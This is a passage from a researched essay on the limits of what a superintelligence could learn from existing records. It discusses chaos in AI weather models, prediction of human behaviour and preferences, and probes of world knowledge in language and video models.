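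They then used Pangu-Weather as a check, accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. Under this rule, changes to the starting state alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% without the check, while Pangu-Weather's gain rose from 14% to 21%. These results are more believable, though two models trained on the same reconstruction could share the same errors. When Vonich and Hakim let the network have a different correction for each day, the error fell by 87%, which may only mean that more freedom allows a closer fit. They now say they are less sure their 30-day result is evidence of a longer horizon.

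### Models without butterflies

Critics have also found that learned models respond unphysically to tiny errors. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig gave Pangu-Weather pairs of almost identical starting states. In a physics-based model, very small differences grow rapidly within hours, but in Pangu-Weather they grew slowly. Chen and colleagues tested four newer systems, including GenCast and AIFS ENS, and concluded that these also reproduce the fast early growth poorly. Their evidence is thinner than Selz and Craig's because they used only one starting date, and because in three of the four systems the errors at scales of about 400 kilometres were already as large as they could get at the first step. Only NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning, began with small errors at that scale and clearly failed to amplify them.

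Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the training data is the cause. ERA5 smooths over individual clouds and gusts, and most models learn from snapshots hours apart, so the data miss the small, fast motions through which errors spread. The researchers tested this on a simple set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on occasional values of the slow variables forecast them about seven times as accurately as networks trained on complete data, but had no butterfly effect. The networks trained on complete data reproduced the rapid growth of errors, which made their forecasts less accurate.

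Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. It has four networks, which forecast in steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Forecasts were useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only two days with one-hour steps. Small errors grew slowly with the 24-hour steps and much faster with the one-hour steps. Part of the drop in useful forecast length probably comes simply from accumulated mistakes, since a forecast with one-hour steps needs 24 times as many steps and each one adds some error.

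Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a network to run the weather backwards. Its results were useful for up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the forward version. Running the real equations backwards should be practically impossible, for the same reason that you can't unstir milk from coffee. Learned models seem to describe a calmer atmosphere than the real one. That helps them forecast large weather systems, but makes them unreliable for estimating how far ahead the weather could be forecast.

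Vonich and Hakim offered another explanation in 2025. Their adjusted forecasts followed the real weather rather than a simulation, so perhaps small errors hardly affect large weather systems, and the models are right to leave those errors out. This could be true, but the evidence is the same fit to known weather that they have since come to doubt. A run of successful 25-day forecasts issued in advance would be far more convincing.

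### Laws, averages and single days

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos to argue that some abilities have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that a vast enough intellect could calculate the whole future if it knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant. Heninger and Johnson reply that nobody can ever know the starting state exactly. Instruments have limited precision, outside influences always affect the system, and quantum mechanics leaves some uncertainty at the scale of atoms.

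Even an error the width of an atom, about 10^(−10) metres, would grow to 100 kilometres in about 100 days if it doubled every two days. That is enough to move a storm from one city to another. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable too.

Their argument holds for predictions of particular outcomes, but a reasoner can know a system's laws without being able to predict its future state. In 1963 Lorenz described a chaotic system with three short equations. No one can forecast it for long from imperfect measurements, yet in 2016 Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz recovered all three equations from simulated records of its motion, even with noise added. They had measurements of every variable and a list of possible terms that included the right ones, so noise was the only serious obstacle, and they overcame it with enough data.

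Averages and probabilities can also be forecast further ahead than the weather on any single day. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes a learned model that forecasts six weeks ahead, although most of the information in the starting state is lost after about two. Its forecast from 29 November 2026 showed Christmas week about 1 °C warmer than normal across most of Europe. ECMWF presents this as a shift in the odds, not a prediction for any particular day. The model's limited skill at this range comes from slow, large-scale patterns and roughly matches that of the physics-based system.

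Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could predict the statistics of simple chaotic systems, perhaps better than we can, but add that in some systems the statistics change unpredictably. On the related problem of climate, Beucler and colleagues think it is probably infeasible to learn from observations alone how the weather's statistics will respond to conditions outside the record, such as much higher levels of greenhouse gases. Raising those levels is an intervention, and a reasoner would need the physics to predict its effects.

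In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram describes a limit that would remain even without noise. He calls some processes computationally irreducible, meaning that even if you know the exact rule and starting state, you have no quicker way to find the outcome than to run every step. His examples include cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by a fixed rule. He trained a neural network on 32 million examples of one automaton, and it predicted the simple regions well but got the complicated ones only roughly right. One network's failure doesn't prove that no shortcut exists, and Wolfram's general principle is a conjecture. He also thinks every such system has "pockets" where shortcuts work, and that these pockets make science possible. His limit concerns computing time more than data, since a superintelligence that knew the rule and starting state could simulate the process without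 new observations.

Chaos creates a need for new observations mainly when the question is about the present or future state of a system. If a superintelligence received every weather record up to today and nothing afterwards, in a year it would still know how air moves as well as it does now, but its knowledge of where the storms are would be useless within weeks. It could still say how often it rains in Paris in October, but it would need a new observation to say whether it is raining there now.

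## Human psychology from records of behaviour

Existing records are a fairly good guide to people in general but a poor guide to a single person. A psychologist may know that most people dislike losing £50 more than they enjoy winning £50, and still be unable to say whether your sister will take a particular bet. More records of behaviour can't solve the problem of working out what people want, because people make mistakes and their choices don't always serve their aims. Even someone who could predict all your sister's decisions might not know what she wants.

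### Ten million choices

The largest attempt to capture general regularities is a model called Centaur. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. In some experiments, people chose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts, while others tested memory or how people learn to sort things into categories. The researchers wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions and what the person saw and chose. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices. They kept Llama's original parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

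To test Centaur, Binz and colleagues held back the data from a tenth of the participants. They scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to each choice these people made, so a lower score is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These scores mean that Centaur typically assigned a 64% chance to the choice the person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

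Binz and colleagues also tried experiments that differed from those in the training data:

| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A third slot machine instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The subject (logic questions based on a law school entrance test) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The gap between the models makes the logic result look more impressive than it is. Questions in that entrance test normally have five options, and a model that gave each option a 20% chance would score ln 5, or 1.61. If the experiment kept all five, Centaur predicted people's answers slightly worse than guessing at random would.

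The other results are good evidence that old records contain regularities that psychologists had not yet modelled. But the records came from experiments designed to reveal those regularities, so Centaur, like the best models of gene switching, depends on past experiments.

### Prediction without a mind

Critics soon asked what Centaur had learned. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested it on the four tasks where it had done best, after removing or replacing information that seemed essential. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when it received no instructions, or false instructions to always answer J. When it received only the string of past choices, it beat them on two of the four.

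This is possible because people's choices follow patterns whatever the task. Someone who has pressed J nine times in a row will probably press it again. Such habits are real facts about people, but a psychologist who runs a gambling task usually wants to know how people weigh risk, and can learn little about that from a model that relies on streaks.

Centaur did use some of the missing information, since its predictions were worse with every altered version of the text than with the original. Part of that drop may have come from the altered text looking unfamiliar. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) proposes a finer test that separates the instructions, what the participant sees, the feedback and the past choices. A model might need only the past choices, or it might use the regular layout of the text to find the choices while ignoring what the sentences mean.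 Earlier studies had tested only the first, more extreme possibility, and only in part.

Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person for a whole session. Suppose the better of two slot machines becomes the worse one halfway through. People notice and switch after several tries. A model that is given their actual choices can change its predictions after they switch, but a model playing alone has to detect the change itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur did poorly when playing alone. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, where the rule changes without warning, it kept using old rules much more than people do.

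The evidence is mixed. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play a slot-machine task alone and reported that it scored 54.1 on average, close to the human average of 52.8, and showed a similar tendency to try the less familiar machine. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* used the same task and found that Centaur failed to reproduce the effect the task was designed to measure, which is that people choose differently when they have one choice left than when they have six.

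Centaur also lacks some human limits. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes tests in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that it recalled more digits than a person could and responded at superhuman speed.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, think that Centaur models behaviour but not the mind. A theory of memory rules out some behaviour, such as remembering long lists of words better than short ones, but Centaur would probably fit invented data showing that behaviour if it were trained on them. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) adds that Centaur reads a story about someone taking part in an experiment and predicts how the story continues, rather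 than taking part itself. Psychologists are divided. In The New York Times (2025), Russ Poldrack of Stanford called the model impressive, while Olivia Guest of Radboud University said that prediction was a red herring.

The critics are right that a model can predict accurately without providing a theory, as with the networks that fitted ellipses to planetary orbits. A superintelligence could presumably find better theories in the same records, but several theories may fit the same behaviour. In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a few digits and then say whether a new digit was among them. Each extra digit in memory added about 38 milliseconds to their response times, which suggests that the mind checks the digits one by one. James Townsend later showed that a mind that checks all the digits at once, but more slowly when there are more of them, can produce the same times. Choosing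 between these theories requires a better-designed task or measurements of the brain.

### Experiments the model could not have read

Predicting the result of a new experiment is a harder test, because the model can't rely on having seen the result. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and their colleagues gathered 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with about 105,000 participants and 476 measured effects. In a typical experiment, some people read a message, others don't, and researchers compare their opinions afterwards. Hewitt's team had GPT-4 answer in the role of many different Americans, with and without the message, and took the difference as its forecast.

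The correlation between GPT-4's forecasts and the real effects was 0.85. It was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which couldn't have been in GPT-4's training data. Ordinary people who tried to forecast the same results did no better. So GPT-4's training text contained enough information about Americans to predict which messages would do more to change their minds.

GPT-4 was less accurate about the size of the effects, which were on average a little over half as large as it predicted. A correlation doesn't reveal this kind of error. If the true effects are 2, 4 and 6 percentage points and the forecasts are 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is still 1. The error is easy to correct once someone has compared forecasts with results, but that comparison requires experiments. GPT-4 also did worse on very large studies that compared many similar treatments, where the differences to predict are smaller.

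In 2025, a Stanford group led by Akaash Kolluri trained a smaller model on 2.9 million answers from 210 social science experiments to improve such forecasts. On experiments it had not seen, the model's predicted distribution of answers was 26% closer to the real one than before this training. The improvement was 71% when the training data included other parts of the same experiment. As with drugs and genes, old results helped most when they were closely related to the new question.

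### A child's grades at fifteen

Forecasts for one person are far less accurate. Since around 2000, researchers have followed thousands of children born in large American cities, interviewing their parents, carers and teachers and later the children themselves. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in which 160 teams used the study's data up to age 9 to predict six outcomes at age 15. The outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted, a parent had lost a job, or a parent had joined a training scheme.

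The teams had 12,942 variables and could see the outcomes for 2,121 families. The organisers scored their predictions for other families by R², the fraction by which a model reduces squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. A perfect model scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. This is a stricter test than counting correct answers. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 6% of the families had faced eviction, so predicting "no eviction" every time would be right 94% of the time without distinguishing one family from another.

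The best R² for grades was 0.19. R² is based on squared errors, so the typical error shrank by only about 10% (√0.81 = 0.9). Material hardship was about as predictable, and the best R² for the other four outcomes was around 0.05. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did nearly as well as the winners.

The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model was no better than predicting the average. The median gain in R² over a model that used only the single most useful variable was 0.01.

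Height was an exception, with an R² of 0.62, but Cantrell and colleagues got almost the same figure using only the child's sex and height at age 9 relative to other children. A few outcomes are stable enough to predict, often with a simple rule.

### Why the forecasts failed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They picked many of these families because the children had done much better or much worse than the best model predicted. The researcher who led each interview didn't know the child's grades or the prediction.

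A boy given the pseudonym Charles reported grades averaging 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, when the model had predicted 3.15. He attended school online, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His mother found out, and his grades recovered. Bella was a happy child whose father died after the last survey that the model could use. Lola's grades averaged 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. An elderly neighbour got her ready for school, and her grandparents gave her an address near a better school, but the survey did not record this help. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest option available. Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

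In hindsight, people can find persuasive stories like these for almost any outcome. Many children lose a parent or play video games and still get the grades a model predicts. Lundberg and colleagues also found no short list of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

They split the expected squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

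Children who are identical in every recorded variable still get different grades, and this variation is the irreducible error. The learning error is the gap between the true average grade of such a group and the model's prediction for it. Better reasoning and records of more children can reduce only the learning error. Recording more variables reduces the irreducible error but may increase the learning error, because the model has more to learn from the same number of children. Even if an expert could cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allow only simple effects and interactions between pairs, a model would have to estimate 500,500 numbers from 2,121 families.

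"Irreducible" therefore means irreducible with those variables. If Bella's father had been ill for years, his doctor might have predicted his death, even though nobody could have predicted it from the survey.

### Digital twins

Researchers have also built "digital twins", language models that are given a person's answers to many questions and then try to answer new ones as that person would. In 2024 a group led by Joon Sung Park gave language models transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The twins matched the participants' answers to a general social survey 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Models given only a few facts such as age, sex and politics reached 71% on the same measure, so much of that accuracy was possible without the interviews.

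A twin can easily match a person's answers when most people agree. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, a twin that always answers yes is right 80% of the time, but it can't be used to predict who will answer no. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's is a better test of whether a twin captures how its original differs from other people.

In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues collected the data for such a test by asking about 2,000 Americans more than 500 questions each. When the same people answered some of the questions again, they agreed with their earlier answers about 82% of the time, and their digital twins agreed with them about 72% of the time. Toubia's group then ran 19 new studies on people from this panel and their twins, comparing them on 164 outcomes. The average correlation was only about 0.2, an R² of 0.04 at best, and the twins' answers varied less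 than people's. Adding the personal detail made the twins somewhat better at ranking people, but hardly better at predicting anyone's exact answer.

Centaur has a related weakness as a model of individuals, because its only information about a person is their earlier choices in the same experiment. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) instead uses a person's choices in one task to help model their choices in another, which is a closer test of whether a record of someone's behaviour reveals anything lasting about them.

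### Missing variables, chance or weak methods

The low ceiling could come from missing variables, from chance or from methods that are too weak, and different evidence bears on each.

For the Fragile Families data, 160 teams and thousands of automated models all predicted about equally well, which counts against the idea that poor methods limited their predictions. It doesn't rule that out, because every one of them had to learn from about 2,000 families. A superintelligence could bring knowledge of children from outside the dataset, and there is some evidence that this would help. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used essays that people born in Britain in 1958 wrote when they were about 11. Language models used the essays to predict the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment did. The essays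 had been on file for half a century, and older statistical methods could make little use of them. The result shows that better methods can find more in the same records, though it comes from one generation in one country.

You can test whether forecasts are missing a variable by recording it and seeing whether they improve. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a small survey predicted who would have or adopt a child better than large government registers did, largely because the survey recorded whether people intended to. A better analysis of the registers might infer some of these intentions, for example from a move to a bigger home, but it couldn't infer an intention that had not yet affected anything on file.

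Chance is the hardest to isolate. For surveys, asking people the same question twice gives a rough limit on accuracy. If their answers match 82% of the time, predictions based only on their earlier answers can't be expected to do much better. Another clue is that scores combining several questions are easier to predict than single answers, since random variation partly cancels out. Cantrell and colleagues found a median R² of 0.06 for these scores and 0.02 for other outcomes. Forecasting one year ahead instead of six would also help isolate chance. If accuracy rose sharply, much of the six-year error would come from events in between, like the death of Bella's father.

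Some of the unpredictability in behaviour may come from the brain itself. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in living sense organs can all behave chaotically, though they can also behave regularly. If the whole brain magnifies tiny disturbances, there is a limit to how far ahead anyone could forecast its activity, as there is with the weather. They think it likely that this makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable, but they say that the main questions are still open. Nobody knows whether disturbances at the scale of atoms grow enough to change a decision or die out first. Such a limit would affect forecasts of particular thoughts and choices more than forecasts of habits, which can last for decades. Deaths in the family, unrecorded neighbours and a basement with a games console can explain the Fragile Families failures without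 chaotic neurons.

The evidence suggests that missing variables and later events cause much of the difficulty in predicting outcomes for individuals, and the British essays suggest that weak methods also contribute. A superintelligence with a person's letters, messages and medical files would have far more information than the survey's 12,942 variables provide. We can only guess how much better its predictions would be, because nobody has tested forecasts over several years with records that rich.

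### What does a losing chess player want?

Even if a superintelligence overcame all these obstacles and could predict exactly what a person would do in any situation, it might still not know what the person wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a goal and a planner, neither of which anyone can observe directly. The goal, R, gives every outcome a score. The planner, p, contains all the person's biases and mistakes and turns the goal into behaviour, p(R).

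Take Anna, who plays chess every week and usually loses. At least five accounts of her fit every move she makes:

| What Anna wants | How she chooses her moves |
|---|---|
| To win | She looks two moves ahead, picks what seems best for her goal, and misses deeper traps |
| To lose | She looks two moves ahead and picks what seems *worst* for her goal |
| To play exactly the moves that she does play | Perfectly |
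| To avoid playing exactly those moves | She always picks the worst option for her goal |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed rule that gives a move for every position |

If Anna wants to lose but always chooses the move that looks worst for that aim, she makes the same moves as someone who is trying to win. In symbols, (−p)(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. The fixed rule in the last row ignores the goal, so it fits any goal.

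Anna's goal can't be identified from her behaviour. More games won't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every position. An experiment won't help either, because it would only produce more behaviour, unlike a drug trial, which could settle whether the drug works. If someone offers her £100 to win and she tries harder, she could still want to lose and have made another mistake.

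Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual solution to this kind of problem, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity as Solomonoff induction does, by the length of the shortest program. Suppose the shortest program that produces all of Anna's moves is 10,000 bits long. Any full account of her has to produce those moves, so none can be much shorter. The account in which she wants nothing is that program plus a few bits to say that the goal is empty, so it is about as short as an account can be. Length also can't show whether Anna is trying to win or to lose, because "pick the highest score" and "pick the lowest score" are about equally long in any sensible programming language, and any small difference would come from the language rather than from Anna.

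The account most of us would give, that she wants to win and isn't very good at chess, is probably longer than the empty one. It has to include which moves were mistakes and how bad they were, and her moves alone don't contain that information. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture, separate from their proof. They cite an experiment in which people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to separate the effect of the bias on each price from how much they really valued the item.

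Simplicity still helps, because the shortest program for Anna's moves may well contain a part that scores positions by how close they are to a win. A reasoner could find this part and would then understand how she plays, but simplicity would give it no reason to call that part her goal rather than just another part of the program.

### Where the extra assumptions come from

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. The obvious source is shared evolution. Other people have brains much like ours, so we can start by supposing that they want roughly what we would want in their place and make the same mistakes. The humans who work out the aliens' minds in Yudkowsky's story can't start from that assumption.

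A superintelligence wouldn't share our ancestry, but it could learn from text the assumptions we make when we interpret each other's behaviour. Novels, court judgments and chess columns are full of remarks about what someone was trying to do and where it went wrong. From these it could learn to predict what people would say about a person's aims and mistakes. It would still have to assume that such judgments are mostly right, which behaviour alone can't prove, but it could make that assumption without a new experiment.

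More ambitiously, an observer could also use evolution to explain our biases, by treating them as the best that a limited brain could do in the conditions in which it evolved. That would reveal how the planner works. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes people's goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they think is certainly false. People who use contraception are an everyday counterexample.

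An observer could also ask Anna what she wants, but would have to assume that people usually say what they want. Without that assumption, her answer that she wants to win doesn't settle the question, because speaking is also behaviour and the Anna who gets everything backwards would say the same thing. The assumption is far smaller than a complete theory of human error, but it has exceptions. The order of questions can change what people say about their own values, and some participants changed their minds when two psychologists argued with them about which of two choices was rational, so there may be no settled answer about some wants.

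Looking inside the brain helps because the theorem applies to an observer who sees only behaviour. Suppose recordings showed that some signal in Anna's brain rises when her position improves, and that she considers possible moves and picks the one that raises it most. It would then be hard to argue that she follows a fixed rule with no goal. Someone would still have to establish that the signal reflects wanting rather than dread, which researchers do through people's reports and experiments on animals and people. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions about goals and planners, with enough data, will make it possible to infer the rest, but they haven't shown which assumptions those are.

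## What language and image models know of the physical world

Neuroscientists can record only a small part of the activity in a brain like Anna's, but researchers can record every number inside a language model. They can also choose its training data. A model trained only on text or only on video is therefore a useful test of what that kind of data contains. If a model trained only on text contains a map of the world, the text must have held enough information to construct one.

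### A map inside a language model

For each word it reads, a language model computes long lists of numbers, one list per layer of the network. A probe is a simple formula that estimates a quantity, such as latitude, from one of these lists. You can build one like this:

1. Give the model thousands of place names, one at a time, and save the numbers from one layer after each name.
2. For most of the places, look up the true latitude and find the weights that bring a weighted sum of the numbers closest to it.
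3. Use the same weights to estimate the latitude of the remaining places, and measure the error.

A probe is a simple formula fitted to predict a fact, such as a place's location, from a model's internal numbers. The formula contains no geography before it is fitted, so if it works on new places, the model's numbers must carry information about where those places are. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) applied this test to Llama-2, a family of open language models from Meta. Its probes predicted the locations of places in the United States and around the world with an R² of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. At 0.9, the typical error is about a third of the error from always guessing the average location (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). Other probes estimated dates, such as the year a historical figure died or a newspaper printed a headline.

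Some of this accuracy comes from the names themselves. You don't need a map to guess that Novosibirsk is in Russia. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far such guessing goes by predicting locations from the short runs of letters in each name. This alone gave an R² of 0.61 for the world and 0.46 for the United States. Garg treats that figure as a floor and asks how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

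(probe score − floor) / (1 − floor)

A probe that scores 0.9 on world places closes (0.9 − 0.61) / 0.39, or 74%, of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. The published probes closed between 63% and 77%, so Llama-2 does hold a rough map of the world and of the United States. The result for New York City was much weaker. The floor there is 0.33, and the probes scored 0.22 on the smallest model and 0.36 on the largest. A probe could reach those scores from borough names and numbers in the text. Books and websites may contain too little information about where each building stands, or Llama-2 may have been too weak to infer it.

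A probe can also find information that a model never uses. In 2022 a group led by Kenneth Li trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A move can flip the opponent's discs, so the list doesn't directly show who owns each square. Li's group used probes to find the board position inside the network. To check whether the model used this information, they altered it, and the model's next moves changed to suit the new position.

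The Othello network also shows how easily a probe can miss information. A simple probe for black and white discs got only 74% of the squares right, below the 80% score from ignoring all flips and assuming each disc still belongs to whoever placed it. The network tracked which discs belong to the player about to move, and a simple probe for that was right 99% of the time, compared with a baseline of 81%. But the same type of network learned to predict orbits without learning Newton's force, so success on a small board with exact rules doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

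### Facts that no document states

A language model could learn a map of the world from sentences that state where places are. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can also learn a fact that none of its training documents states. They further trained a language model on documents that gave only the distances between known cities and an unnamed city, identified by a code number. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, without being given the distances in the question or writing out any reasoning.

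The documents contained enough information to identify the city. A city 344 kilometres from London and 878 kilometres from Berlin must be at one of two points, Paris or a spot in the North Sea, and the distance from Madrid rules out the sea. In other experiments, models trained only on the results of single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could describe the function connecting them. These inferences were unreliable, though, particularly with smaller models and more complicated patterns.

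This is direct evidence that records can imply facts nobody wrote down, and that a machine can extract them. But the model already had a map, as Kepler already had geometry, and only had to place one more city on it, for which three distances are enough. Finding a law that no one has thought of would require a far larger search.

### Colour from words

Colour is a harder test of what a model can learn from text, because it seems to be something you have to see. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues took language models trained only on text and compared their representations of colour words with CIELAB, a standard chart in which the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people. The models tended to represent similar-looking colours with similar numbers, and the match with CIELAB was better for warm colours than for cool ones.

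*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds the same kind of match in newer models, but mainly in the early and middle layers. It fades towards the output, where the network's activations are used to predict the next word. The match was also three to four times as strong for descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", as for those without one, such as "dull teal". So the models' representation of colour depends heavily on a few common colour words, much as someone blind from birth can learn from conversation that orange lies between red and yellow but may learn much less about teal.

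Text can teach more than the order of colours. According to *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), models trained on text alone can show a grasp of visual concepts through the programs they write, and they adapt quickly when connected to a camera or a set of images. The paper divides this head start into a part that helps with perception and a part that helps with reasoning about what is in view. It also notes that researchers can train a model to answer questions about pictures without giving it the pictures. The model learns to exploit the wording of the questions, so a correct answer, such as "yellow" for a banana in a photograph, may not show that a model used the image.

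### Balls that turn round

Video comes closer than text to the webcam in Yudkowsky's story, because it records events without anyone having to describe them. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a video generator can learn the laws of motion by predicting what comes next. They simulated coloured balls that rolled at constant speed, collided without losing energy, or fell after a sideways throw. The generators learned from up to three million of these videos. In each test, the generators received the first three frames, enough to work out how fast the balls were moving, and had to produce the rest.

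The results were almost perfect for balls with sizes and speeds inside the range of the training videos. The largest model's average error in the speed of a rolling ball was 0.012, close to the 0.010 error that comes from measuring the speed in a correct video. For sizes and speeds outside that range, the error rose to 0.427, about 36 times as much. Using larger models and more training videos didn't fix this larger error.

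The generators' mistakes suggest that they were copying similar training videos rather than applying a law. Kang and colleagues trained one on fast balls moving in both directions and then gave it the opening frames of a video of a slow ball. In the frames it generated, the ball sometimes reversed direction. Another generator, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a red square into a ball. Colour had the most influence on which training videos counted as similar, followed by size, speed and shape.

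Within the training range, a physical law and many remembered cases lead to the same predictions, so the videos alone give no reason to choose between them. A person would expect a slow ball to keep rolling because that is the simpler rule. The generators evidently had no such bias toward simplicity, though a superintelligence presumably would. The result is therefore better evidence of how these generators learn than of what the videos contained.

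The generators did better at combining familiar things in new ways. Kang and colleagues used four of eight objects in each video, which gives 70 possible combinations, and trained on 60 of them. On the other ten, the share of videos that looked physically wrong fell from 67% to 10% as the training set grew from 600,000 videos to six million. Most real scenes are new combinations of familiar things, so a generator trained on enough footage could produce realistic videos of almost any ordinary scene even if it had not learned the physical laws.

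### Dominoes and rubber ducks

Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed unusual scenes to test video generators in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). Their test, Physics-IQ, has 66 experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes, so the dominoes beyond it should stay up. A generator receives either a single frame or the first three seconds and must produce the next five seconds. A program then compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos. Each experiment was filmed twice, and a score of 100 means that the generated video is as close to the first take as the second take is. The best generator of early 2025 scored 29.5, and generators' scores were unrelated to how realistic their videos looked.

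Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found faults in the test itself. More than a third of the text prompts were unclear, and some were wrong about what happened in the video. They rewrote the prompts, removed movement that had nothing to do with the experiment and changed the scoring. With the new scoring, six generators got these results in 2026:

| Generator | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
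|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 15.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 23.8 | 25.3 |

Wan 2.2 would score 35.4 under the original rules, about six points more than the best generator of early 2025. Specialised training can raise scores further. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports 43.6 under the new scoring for its own adapted generator, working from a single image and a longer prompt. A developer can also raise a score by choosing among several attempts, as *Cosmos 3* (2026) does in some tests. This gives a better video without improving the generator.

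Sora 2's results show that the score may have little to do with physics. With the original prompts, it scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025 and 15.7 in April 2026. Rewriting the prompts recovered nearly half the loss, largely because the camera then moved less. A moving camera changes every pixel, so it ruins the score even if the dominoes fall correctly.

The test also gives some of the generators incomplete information. A single frame of a ball leaving a pipe doesn't show how fast the ball is going. In one example, the original prompt didn't mention the speed either, and HunyuanVideo-1.5 showed the ball stopping before it reached a rubber duck. Even a perfect physicist would therefore score below 100 on some of these scenes, and nobody has measured by how much.

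### Recognising what they can't produce

A video generator may also have learned more physics than its videos show. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied generators that refine random noise into a video in steps. They ran this process backwards from existing videos, some of them physically impossible, and recorded the network's internal values along the way. Using these values, a simple probe could tell possible videos from impossible ones about 81% of the time in the best of three generators, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result among networks built to analyse video was 71%.

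The same kind of probe did no better than guessing on the compressed video that goes into the generator. So the network itself must compute something that separates possible events from impossible ones, even though nobody labelled its training videos that way. A more flexible probe might still find some surface difference in the compressed video, as Garg found in the place names. Telling possible events from impossible ones is also easier than producing a correct video, just as most people can see that a drawing of a bicycle is wrong without being able to draw one correctly.

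Video generators learn some kinds of physics more easily than others. *LikePhys* (2025) measured how often they rated an impossible video as more likely than a possible one. They made the fewest errors with light and shadow, probably because every image contains examples of both. The error rate was 30 to 40% for water from a tap and often exceeded 70% for complicated river flows, where random guessing would give 50%. Errors were also high for the conservation of mass and momentum, which require a model to track a whole scene over time.

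Models that answer questions in words have the same uneven record. In *PhysicsMind* (2026), models that handle both images and text correctly answered between 25% and 85% of questions about simple mechanics, where guessing would get about 25%. GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, got 70% on questions about balance points and levers. All of these models were trained on physics textbooks, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that they had inferred the laws from the pictures.

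### Measurements the models inherited

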